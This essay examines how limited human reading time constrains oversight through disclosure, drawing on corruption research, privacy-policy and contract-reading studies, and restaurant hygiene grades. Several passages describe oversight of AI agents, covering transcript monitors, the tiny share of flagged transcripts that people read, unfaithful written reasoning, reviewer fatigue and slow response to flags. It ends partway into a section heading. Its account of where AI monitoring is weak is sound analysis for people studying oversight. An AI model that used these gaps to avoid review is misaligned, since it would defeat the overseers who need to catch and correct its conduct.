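# Human Reading Capacity as a Limit on Oversight Through Transparency

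## What it means for reading to limit oversight

Oversight through disclosure means controlling an organisation, an official or a machine by making its conduct open to inspection. A government that wants safer food or more honest share sales can forbid particular acts, or it can require sellers to publish information and leave buyers, journalists and competitors to respond. The United States has required such disclosure since at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, according to Weil, Graham and Fung's *Targeting Transparency* (2013).

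Companies that develop AI now apply a similar method to their own systems. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks by itself, produces a transcript, a full record of its reasoning, its actions and the results it received. People can read the transcript for signs of misconduct, or have a monitor, usually another language model, read it and flag anything suspicious.

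Each of these arrangements has an overseer, the person or body that must judge the other party's conduct and, if necessary, correct it. Overseers have limited time, and the material open to them has often grown far beyond what they can read. How much this matters depends on what else must happen before a disclosure does any good.

### From record to action

For disclosure to lead to correction, a record of the conduct must exist and be true, and the overseer must read the part that matters, understand it, and have the power to act. If any one of these conditions fails, the misconduct goes uncorrected.

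Political scientists have described much the same chain in other words. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, reserve "transparency" for information that anyone can get who looks for it. "Publicity" means that a broad audience has actually taken the information in, and "accountability" that the wrongdoer pays a price. In their model an official takes a bribe when

benefit of the bribe > perceived probability of being held to account × cost of being held to account.

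Suppose a bribe is worth 10 to an official, and punishment would mean a loss of 60. If the official expects a one in ten chance of punishment, the expected loss is 6, so taking the bribe is worthwhile. At one in five, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the bribe is worth. More readers can raise the chance of punishment, but where no court or election can penalize the official, the expected loss stays at zero no matter how many people read.

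Lindstedt and Naurin tested the idea on 107 countries, using press freedom to represent transparency, education the public's ability to take in information, and free elections its power to punish. Press freedom was associated with markedly less corruption where education and elections were strong, and with almost no difference where both were weak. An earlier study of 68 countries had implied that if Nigeria had Norway's press freedom, its corruption would fall to the level of Belgium, which ranked 26th. After accounting for the quality of Nigeria's elections, Lindstedt and Naurin predicted that it would move only from 108th place to about 81st, and the estimate was so uncertain that Nigeria might not move at all. Education is a rough measure of reading, and the corruption scores are subjective, but the result fits the view that transparency depends on the public's ability to take in information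 and punish better than the view that openness works by itself.

Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle" that also includes the company's response. Consumers must see and understand the new information and use it in their choices, and the company must then notice the changed choices and respond in a way that serves the policy. But they also report that some chemical companies that had to disclose toxic pollution began to cut it before the public or the press had reacted. Disclosure can therefore work before anyone reads it, provided that the discloser expects readers.

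An AI model's written record may itself be unreliable, because the model may do part of its work without writing it down, and what it does write may not reflect the computation behind its answer (the problem of faithfulness). For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature on the signals that overseers use, including written reasoning. They conclude that the foundations of present oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes.

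### Attention as the scarce resource

The classic statement of the reading problem comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon described neighbours who bought their daughter a pair of rabbits and soon lived in a world rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. Information likewise uses up its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the resources information uses are therefore the recipient's, and a producer who counts only the resources needed to make and send it will send too much.

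*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's best example, which concerns a foreign ministry. In busy periods the ministry's teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches, so it bought much faster line printers to replace them. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the minister, could process the larger volume, even though their capacity was the bottleneck.

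Simon's rule for filters was that a new unit or computer lightens the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it passes on. The rule applies to a summary, an audit office or an AI monitor as much as to the management systems of 1971. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, a discussant of Simon's talk, thought this picture of attention was too simple. He thought paying attention included noticing that something does not fit, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying the response out and learning from the result. A filter that helps people notice a problem may not help them with the later steps.

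Lindstedt and Naurin called the fear of overload "somewhat overanxious", pointing out that three of the four comparative studies that measured transparency had found less corruption where transparency was greater. Their argument is reasonable for newspapers and public records, which journalists and political rivals have reasons to search, but weaker for machine-produced material that few outsiders are allowed to see. Economists have since formally modeled limited attention, including how investors treat company news.

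### Reading capacity and coverage

Reading capacity is the amount of text that an overseer can read with understanding in the time available. Coverage is the share of the disclosed material that the overseer reads:

coverage = reading capacity ÷ volume disclosed,

up to a maximum of one.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction is 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower. At the average rate, someone who reads for six hours a day can read about 86,000 words.

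Language models process text in tokens, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with roughly three quarters of an English word. At that rate, the day's reading is about 114,000 tokens, and one person needs about 17 and a half working days to read a transcript of two million tokens. The conversion is approximate. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, so the same transcript could take from 14 to 19 days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives about 555,000 words per million tokens on the company's newer tokenizer, compared with 750,000 on older ones, so the transcript would take about 13 days on the newer one.

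Overseers probably read more slowly than these figures suggest. The figures describe people reading ordinary prose for its meaning, whereas an overseer is looking for the one step that went wrong in a transcript that may contain code and error messages. Some of the older tests that Brysbaert reviews are closer to that task, because students had to mark an out-of-place word in each of a series of short paragraphs. On one test with fairly hard paragraphs, they read only 130 to 154 words a minute, a pace at which two million tokens would take 27 to 32 days. Speed reading would help little, because readers lose much of the meaning above 1,000 words a minute, and even at that rate the transcript would take more than four days.

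The volumes can be much larger than two million tokens. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which by the report's estimate would take 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. Nobody needs to read them to trust the proof, because a machine has verified it, but there is no such shortcut for finding out how the agents behaved along the way.

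According to the same report, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000 of those flagged and at best one in a million of the total. Automated filters and summaries select these 50, so the low coverage does not by itself prove that oversight is poor. But oversight then depends almost entirely on that selection, and Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

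### When reading is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding if loosening it would improve the result and loosening the others would not. Suppose an inspectorate receives 1,000 reports a year, 50 of them from firms that broke the rules, and its inspectors have time to read 100. If the violators' reports are spread evenly through the pile, the inspectors will read five of them. The table shows how many violations the inspectors correct, and what happens when they read twice as many reports.

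| Situation | Corrected when inspectors read 100 reports | Corrected when they read 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports are true and clear, and inspectors can fine every violator | 5 | 10 |
| Violators falsify their reports | 0 | 0 |
| Reports are true, but inspectors recognise only one violation in five | 1 | 2 |
| Reports are true and clear, but the budget covers three prosecutions | 3 | 3 |

Reading is the binding constraint only where the reports are true and clear and the inspectors can fine everyone they catch. If the reports are falsified, the inspectors could read all 1,000 and correct nothing, and an unannounced visit to one factory would do more. If the inspectors can afford only three prosecutions, extra reading adds to the list of violators who go unpunished. For inspectors who miss four violations in five, doubling their reading corrects one more violation, while training them to recognise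 every violation would correct four more with no extra reading. Neither limit is strictly binding in this case, because easing either one helps, but it is fairly clear that the money should go to training.

Reading capacity limits oversight in a given case if more of it would have changed the outcome, with everything else the same. A reader's failure to understand a technical text counts as a shortage of capacity only if the reader could have mastered it with more time, such as another week. The outcome includes what the overseen party does in anticipation of being read. For example, an official who expects more readers may refuse a bribe.

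### Unread, misunderstood, buried or late

People often blame "too much information" for quite different failures, and extra reading capacity helps with some of them much more than with others.

The simplest case is a disclosure that nobody reads. One document may be too long (overload), or there may be too many documents (accumulation). More reading capacity helps if the unread part contained the evidence and someone wanted to look for it. Lindstedt and Naurin observe that many public records stay unread because they interest only a small group. Having more time would not lead the rest of the public to read them.

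An overseer may also read a disclosure and fail to understand it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. The existing display showed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The new interface increased their reading capacity, but these results suggest that reading speed was not what limited their accuracy.

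The two problems overlap because volume can also damage understanding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex, though the team's recorded coverage may still be high.

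A discloser can also bury the evidence on purpose. Caulfield quotes the economist Martin Shubik, another discussant of Simon's 1971 talk, warning that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by supplying financial details and footnotes that they do not understand. This failure differs from others because the party being overseen controls how much there is to read. If the overseer doubles the number of readers and the discloser doubles the number of pages, the same share of the pages gets read. A limit on length, or a duty to put the important facts first, may then help more than another reader.

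The remaining failure is that oversight comes too late. Pistillo and colleagues split the delay into the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. More readers might have shortened this last delay if the reviewer spent it reading, but not if it was spent finding someone with the authority to stop the run. Limited reading capacity would more clearly cause delay during a surge of flags. At 50 transcripts a week, a backlog of 5,000 would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, though Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

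## Consumer contracts and privacy notices

Most people's experience of overseeing companies through disclosure comes from being customers. A person who installs an app or insures a house receives a standard-form contract, which the seller writes in advance and does not negotiate, and often a privacy policy, which describes what the company does with personal data. American law generally treats buyers as having agreed to reasonable terms even if they have not read them. Researchers have measured how long these documents would take to read and how much of them people actually read.

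### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure as a whole has failed. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of their book, describes it as perhaps the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law. Disclosures overload people by explaining complicated facts in complicated language to those who need them because they lack expertise. Even if every document were clear, people receive too many to attend to more than a few.

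Their main example is the American mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, redesigned its mortgage forms, and the new versions did well in laboratory tests. But the Bureau's form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives at signing, in a stack that can easily exceed 100 pages. Other laws require forms on subjects such as insurance, taxes, privacy and fraud, and no single agency has the authority to shrink the stack. Ben-Shahar and Schneider liken attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who adds a disclosure uses up some of the attention that the others need, without taking that into account. Simon's foreign ministry could have decided to buy fewer printers, but nobody decides how much disclosure American consumers receive in total.

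Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect little from the usual remedies. They argue that decades of simplification have achieved little, and that one well-designed form does nothing about the other 49. They also expect little help from psychology, because a form that corrects one bias can trigger another. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they add that intermediaries who digest complex information for consumers are a substitute for mandated disclosure and do not need it. They would abolish mandates that fail and would not necessarily replace them.

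The argument about accumulation is the strongest part of this case, because it explains how a form can succeed in a test and fail in use. The claim about intermediaries is less convincing. A reviewer can test a toaster without the manufacturer's help, but cannot easily find out who buys a website's user data unless the company discloses it.

### Hours needed and seconds spent

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of every website visited in a year, once each. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 with a median of 2,514. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

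The number of sites took more guesswork, because the audience-measurement company Nielsen had only weekly and monthly figures. From these, McDonald and Cranor estimated that people visited 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. They multiplied both by 12, then cut the results by 34% and 26% respectively to allow for repeat visits, which left 467 sites at work and 995 at home. The calculation is then:

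2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy

10 minutes × 1,462 sites = 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year.

That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The article's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its calculation.) The estimate ranges from 181 to 304 hours, depending on the assumed length of policies and number of sites. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, based on an online test in which participants took about 6.3 minutes to find one simple fact in a policy. McDonald and Cranor valued the full reading time across the United States at $781 billion a year, when all online advertising in the country was worth about $21 billion.

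The count of sites is the weakest input, but halving it would still leave about 120 hours. A more serious objection is that nobody needs to read every policy. As McDonald and Cranor point out, someone who worries only about credit card theft can ignore sites that never ask for a card number. But people who compared the policies of rival sites, as regulators hoped they would, might need twice as long. Policies may also have grown since 2008. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected ten policies from top free apps for *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*. Those policies averaged about 5,260 words, roughly double the earlier median, though ten apps are a small sample.

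Almost no one reads consumer contracts online. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, and most of those read no more than a small part. Making the licence easier to find hardly helps. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, which draws on the browsing of 47,399 households at 81 software retailers, reports that it increased viewing by about 0.36 percent.

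Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these students, 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read about 5% of the text at normal speed. One clause required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and another allowed their data to be shared with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

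*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the exercise with 500 adults aged 50 or over and found similar results. Of all participants, 78% skipped the privacy policy and 91% accepted it, although it let NameDrop switch on their cameras and microphones at any time. 83% also accepted terms that required them to provide a kidney or another "redundant organ".

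These results probably somewhat overstate how careless people are. The older participants thought they were evaluating a website before its launch and could delete the account afterwards, and no court would enforce a term requiring someone to give up a kidney. Students who declined the terms had spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, which hints that reading matters, although wary people may be more likely both to read and to refuse.

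### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Low readership need not be a problem if a few careful customers lead sellers to offer everyone better terms. The legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde made this informed-minority argument about contract terms in 1979. A seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers must offer both the same contract. If enough readers would go elsewhere over a bad term, the seller profits by offering all customers a better one. Courts and scholars have often used the argument to oppose regulation of standard contracts.

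How many readers the argument needs depends on what the better term costs. Suppose every reader, and nobody else, would refuse to buy without it. Offering the term then pays if

share of buyers who read × profit per sale > cost of the term per customer.

If a seller makes $40 profit per sale and a third of buyers read the contract, the seller gains by offering any term those readers insist on that costs less than about $13 per customer. A third was enough in Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example about prices. If 0.2% read, as in the software data, the limit is 8 cents.

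An earlier version of the software study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen's *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009), includes a similar comparison for a real term, the promise of maintenance and support. Sellers would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to offer maintenance and support. The same would probably be true with ten times as many readers, and perhaps with a hundred times. Online software should have been a favourable market for the informed-minority argument, because comparing sellers takes a few clicks and the licence determines what the buyer may do with the product. The result counts heavily against the argument in that market and raises doubts about it in markets where comparison is harder.

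Bakos and colleagues note that reputation, the threat of lawsuits and customers' own experience may keep sellers from imposing whatever terms they like, though browsing data cannot test these influences. They also cite an analysis of 647 software licences. Nearly all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules do, but some did not go as far as the law allowed. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of suspicious products such as free software, so some of the little attention they gave went to riskier purchases.

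### Disclosure that works without consumers reading it

In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb accepts much of their account of why disclosure rarely improves careful decisions. But he argues that their main criticism does not apply to disclosures that aim to push people's beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction without requiring much deliberation. He also rejects a general presumption against disclosure, which he considers as dogmatic as a presumption against rules that limit choice. He wants researchers to test which disclosures work.

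Another critic, writing in The Regulatory Review, names several disclosures that may work: the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, fuel-economy figures for cars, greenhouse gas reporting and the financial reports of listed companies. The critic cites no measured effects for these, so they are candidates for Bubb's tests rather than proof that disclosure works. More importantly, a company that must collect and publish its emissions figures may examine its own conduct and change it, as some chemical companies did before the public reacted to their pollution reports.

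The same critic objects that the book treats private fine print as if the government had required it. Apple's lawyers, for example, wrote the long iTunes terms largely to protect the company. Software licences are similar, so the licence data are better evidence of how little people read than of whether government mandates work.

A privacy policy can also restrain a company when customers don't read it, because a regulator can. McDonald and Cranor explain that American websites generally did not have to publish a policy, but once they did, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue them for deception if they broke it. One official who reads a policy after a complaint may therefore protect millions of people who never opened it. But a company can reduce the risk of enforcement by promising very little. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) lists undefined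 phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "best efforts" among the common problems of privacy policies. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

### Reading without understanding

Most studies of consumer contracts give people a whole document and then ask questions about it, so a wrong answer could mean that they did not read it or did not understand it. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), in *Read but Not Understood?*, largely removed the first explanation by showing people only the relevant passage. They asked 2,440 American homeowners whether a typical home insurance policy would cover the loss in each of seven cases. Some saw the passage that settled the case, taken from the most common standard policy, and the others answered from general beliefs.

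Seeing the passage made people more accurate in three cases, by 13 to 34 percentage points. In another three it made them less accurate, by 18 to 33 points, and in the last it made no difference. Respondents who saw the text were also more confident. Higher income and experience with insurance did not noticeably improve accuracy.

In one of the failures, a homeowner stopped using an electrical switch after seeing it spark, and the switch later caused a fire. The policy covers the fire. It excludes losses from "neglect", which seems to rule out payment, but it defines neglect as failing to protect property during or after a loss. Respondents who saw the passage were 32 points less likely to realise that the fire was covered. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that people stop reading, or stop reading carefully, once they think they have the answer. Insurance policies make this mistake more likely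 because they often grant broad cover and then restrict it further down.

The experiment has some limits. People without the text could be right by luck, for instance by assuming that insurance covers fires, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from readers abandoning a lucky guess. The researchers also could not tell whether respondents had stopped reading or had misread the rest. But more time would probably not solve the problem, because the researchers made the same mistake themselves. Three of the four are professors who specialise in insurance or consumer finance, and the team had chosen the passages, yet they misjudged a case about a collapsed deck until advanced AI models identified a later clause that reversed the answer.

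### Language models as readers

If AI can catch an error that insurance experts missed, it might also read contracts for ordinary customers. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher call programs that do this "smart readers". According to the abstract of one of their studies, which the consumer group Public Citizen posted, language models shortened contracts by 49% and made college-level text readable for fifth-grade pupils without losing too much essential information. A short, readable summary can still be wrong, and more recent studies have tested accuracy directly.

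Aryal and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in January 2026, with experts who had labelled a collection of privacy policies. For data that companies collect themselves, about 82% of the items the models marked were correct (precision), and the models found about 71% of the items the experts had marked (recall). For data shared with third parties, precision was 91% and recall was again 71%. These scores were comparable to the rates at which human experts agree with one another, and far better than the 5% coverage of the NameDrop students.

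For a customer, a missed clause is usually worse than a false alarm, so recall matters more than precision. *Privy* (Sun, 2026) reports 98% precision for a browser assistant that lists people's privacy rights on a website and helps them use those rights, for example by drafting an email to the company. The assistant completed 96% of the tasks in tests on 14 websites. These are good results, but an assistant with high precision can still miss some rights.

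Applying a contract to a situation is harder than finding a passage in it. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested several language models on 58 scenarios under each of ten insurance contracts. The models mostly interpreted the terms correctly but made more mistakes on the most complex contracts. When a contract had no clause about a situation, they often wrongly treated that as a reason to deny the claim, which could discourage a customer from asking the insurer.

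Older models, at least, have also had trouble judging fairness. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash often rated unfair clauses as fairer than their labels indicated. *Text to Trust* (2025) reported better results. Models trained specifically on such clauses performed best overall, but general models caught a large share of the unfair clauses without that training. The best current models are stronger than any in these tests, so they probably make fewer errors.

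Even a better model cannot supply information that a policy leaves out. In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) tested a browser assistant with 22 people and found that it sometimes invented facts. They then made it answer from passages retrieved from the policy itself and ran the same questions again. The assistant no longer invented facts, but it answered some questions by saying that the policy did not provide enough context for a reliable answer. These replies are an improvement, but they do not tell the customer what the company does.

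### When the customer cannot bargain

A third contributor to The Regulatory Review's debate on the book thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider focus on a symptom of a deeper problem. A company that makes thousands of sales can afford to have lawyers perfect every clause, while a customer who makes many small purchases can't practically study and negotiate all the terms. The law then holds the customer to those terms. In some car sales, for example, the dealer hands over the car before the loan is final. After the buyer has traded in the old car and stopped looking for credit, the dealer may demand a more expensive loan. Reading the financing clause would give the buyer some warning, but this critic would rather change the law to prevent dealers from doing this.

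The terms of generative AI services raise the same problem. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines them from the position of an EU consumer. It finds missing information, a significant imbalance of power, and duties that customers cannot fulfil without breaking the terms. Customers who read the terms carefully would discover this last conflict but could not resolve it.

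AI readers could reduce the company's advantage of scale, since a program can read a thousand contracts almost as easily as one. The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) describes programs that would score a contract, compare it with the industry average and point to competitors with better terms. These programs might create the informed minority that was missing from the software data. In the earlier example, if 10% of buyers used such a program and followed its advice, the seller would gain by offering any term that cost less than $4 per customer, up from 8 cents.

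For that to happen, sellers must offer different terms and buyers must be willing to switch. More reading capacity could then help a great deal, if the program also understands what it reads. It would help much less where every seller uses the same clause or buyers have no real alternative. McDonald and Cranor point out that a shopper can buy the same book from several retailers, but Wikipedia has no direct substitute. In such cases the customer is limited mainly by a lack of power, and a rule against the harmful term would help more than extra reading.

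Sometimes the necessary terms are not published. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether merchants' websites give an AI shopping agent enough information to follow a buyer's instructions, such as a maximum total cost or a right to return the goods. In this pilot, by the company Evolutionairy AI, the published terms were never enough to confirm that a purchase would meet the instructions. Every merchant had left either the total price or a refund term undetermined.

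## Restaurant hygiene grades and other short labels

When customers do not read the information they are given, the usual response is to shorten it. Restaurant hygiene grades make it almost as short as possible. They reduce an inspector's report on a kitchen to one letter on the door, which a customer can read in a second while deciding whether to go in.

For years restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of disclosure that works. Fung, Graham and Weil made them the model for their theory of transparency, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who think most mandated disclosure fails, at one point treated them as an exception. Much of this reputation came from a single study of Los Angeles, which credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness.

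### From inspection to letter

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but until then restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

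*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) describes how the scoring worked. An inspector started from 100 points and deducted a set number for each violation, for example 5 for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a toilet that worked but was unclean. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to require restaurants to post the card. By the end of 1998, cities with about 80% of the restaurants in the study required it.

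### Scores, revenue and hospital admissions

Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and the end of 1998. Most of this increase came from two changes to the county's scoring rules, which added about 8 points and then about 2. Jin and Leslie attributed a further 4.4 points to compulsory posting of the cards.

Jin and Leslie matched inspections to the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants to find out whether customers cared about the grades. Inspectors came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

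Higher scores could have come from more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which kitchen hygiene should not affect. In 1998 admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state, while admissions for other digestive disorders in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using a statistical model of admissions from 1995 to 1999, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced foodborne admissions by about 20%. This estimate is based on small numbers, since Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 foodborne admissions a year.

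### Why the health effect did not survive

While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that the trial would have difficulty detecting even a 20% effect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and mandatory salmonella reports from doctors and laboratories going back to 1964.

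The longer records include one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It occurred in the mid-1990s, mostly in Southern California and with little effect in the north, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, so cases were already falling when restaurant grading began. They fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

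| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak, and their comparison group was the rest of California, including the north. They therefore attributed the end of a regional outbreak to the grades. Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test, running the same model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of those counties had changed its grading policy, yet the model estimated a fall of about 24% there, close to the 27% it estimated for Los Angeles from the same data.

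There was also a fault in the model. A comparison of this kind should calculate

effect = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change in foodborne illness elsewhere) − (change in other disorders in Los Angeles − change in other disorders elsewhere).

If "elsewhere" means the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by about 19% in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% in Los Angeles and 9% elsewhere. The effect is (−19 + 19) − (8 − 9) = 1, which is practically zero. But the original model allowed only one trend for all illnesses outside Los Angeles, so it averaged the 19% fall and the 9% rise into a 5% fall and used that for both kinds of illness. With the model's estimates for Los Angeles, a 20% fall and a 9% rise, the result is (−20 + 5) − (9 + 5) = −29, which looks like a large benefit.

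With all of California as the comparison, correcting the model reduces the estimated effect from about 27% to 18%, which is still statistically significant. The effect disappears only when the analysis also accounts for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours or by adding campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning, so that salmonella counts for less.

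Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave good reasons to doubt this. Any such benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors needed months to issue cards to more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the apparent effect reached full size across the region in the first quarter of 1998. The decline had also begun in 1994, more than three years before the first card.

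The outbreak is therefore a much better explanation, but that doesn't prove the grades had no effect on health. With Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory cards is zero, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the improved methods could miss a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence from Los Angeles still suggests that customers read the cards and acted on them, but it can't show whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

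### What one letter leaves out

Under the 1998 rules, a restaurant that kept food at the wrong temperature and failed to sanitise its utensils lost 10 points and got an A, the same grade as a spotless restaurant. Losing one more point would have lowered its grade to a B, which gives both restaurants and inspectors a reason to care about the boundary.

Jin and Leslie noticed a spike in scores at exactly 90 once the cards appeared. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found a more extreme case in San Diego, where 703 establishments scored 90 and two scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. Restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to reach 90, or inspectors may have overlooked a violation when a restaurant was about to miss an A.

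*Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) separates these explanations using eleven kinds of violation for which Los Angeles inspectors can deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on how serious they judge the violation to be. Restaurants on the edge of a better grade were 28–40% more likely to receive the smaller deduction, even compared with cleaner restaurants. In inspections where this choice could affect the grade, it probably improved the grade 27% of the time. Restaurants aiming for 90 would not produce this pattern, so inspectors' discretion must account for at least part of the bunching.

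In 2017 the county tried to stop this by deducting 3 extra points from any restaurant with more than one 4-point violation. Two such violations alone would give a score of 89 and a B. But if the inspector records one of them as a 2-point violation, the extra deduction doesn't apply and the restaurant scores 94. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new rule could lower a restaurant's grade.

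Some inspectors respond strongly to the effect on the grade and others not at all. Makofske found that those who respond were generally stricter and may report violations more reliably overall, while the others often chose the smaller deduction whether or not a grade depended on it. A county that removed the inspectors who bend the rules near a grade boundary might therefore end up with less accurate reports.

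New York introduced grades in 2010. Its restaurants receive more varied grades than San Diego's, but the scores behind them do little to predict how clean a restaurant will be later. Ho found that a restaurant's score explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next comparable inspection, against about a quarter in San Diego, where the letter grades hide the useful information in the scores. He suggests that New York's more complicated criteria make it harder for inspectors to score consistently. He found no discernible effect of New York's grades on foodborne illness, and disputes over grades drew inspectors away from the restaurants that posed the greatest risk.

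One remedy is to keep the letter for customers and publish the full record for people with time to study it. San Diego County puts the scores from a restaurant's last three routine inspections online, with general descriptions of the violations, according to NBC 7 San Diego. Ho would go further and release all the inspection data in a form that computers can process, so that journalists, researchers and companies could produce better summaries. The full record would restore what the letter leaves out, but not violations that an inspector played down or never wrote down.

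### What a useful summary needs

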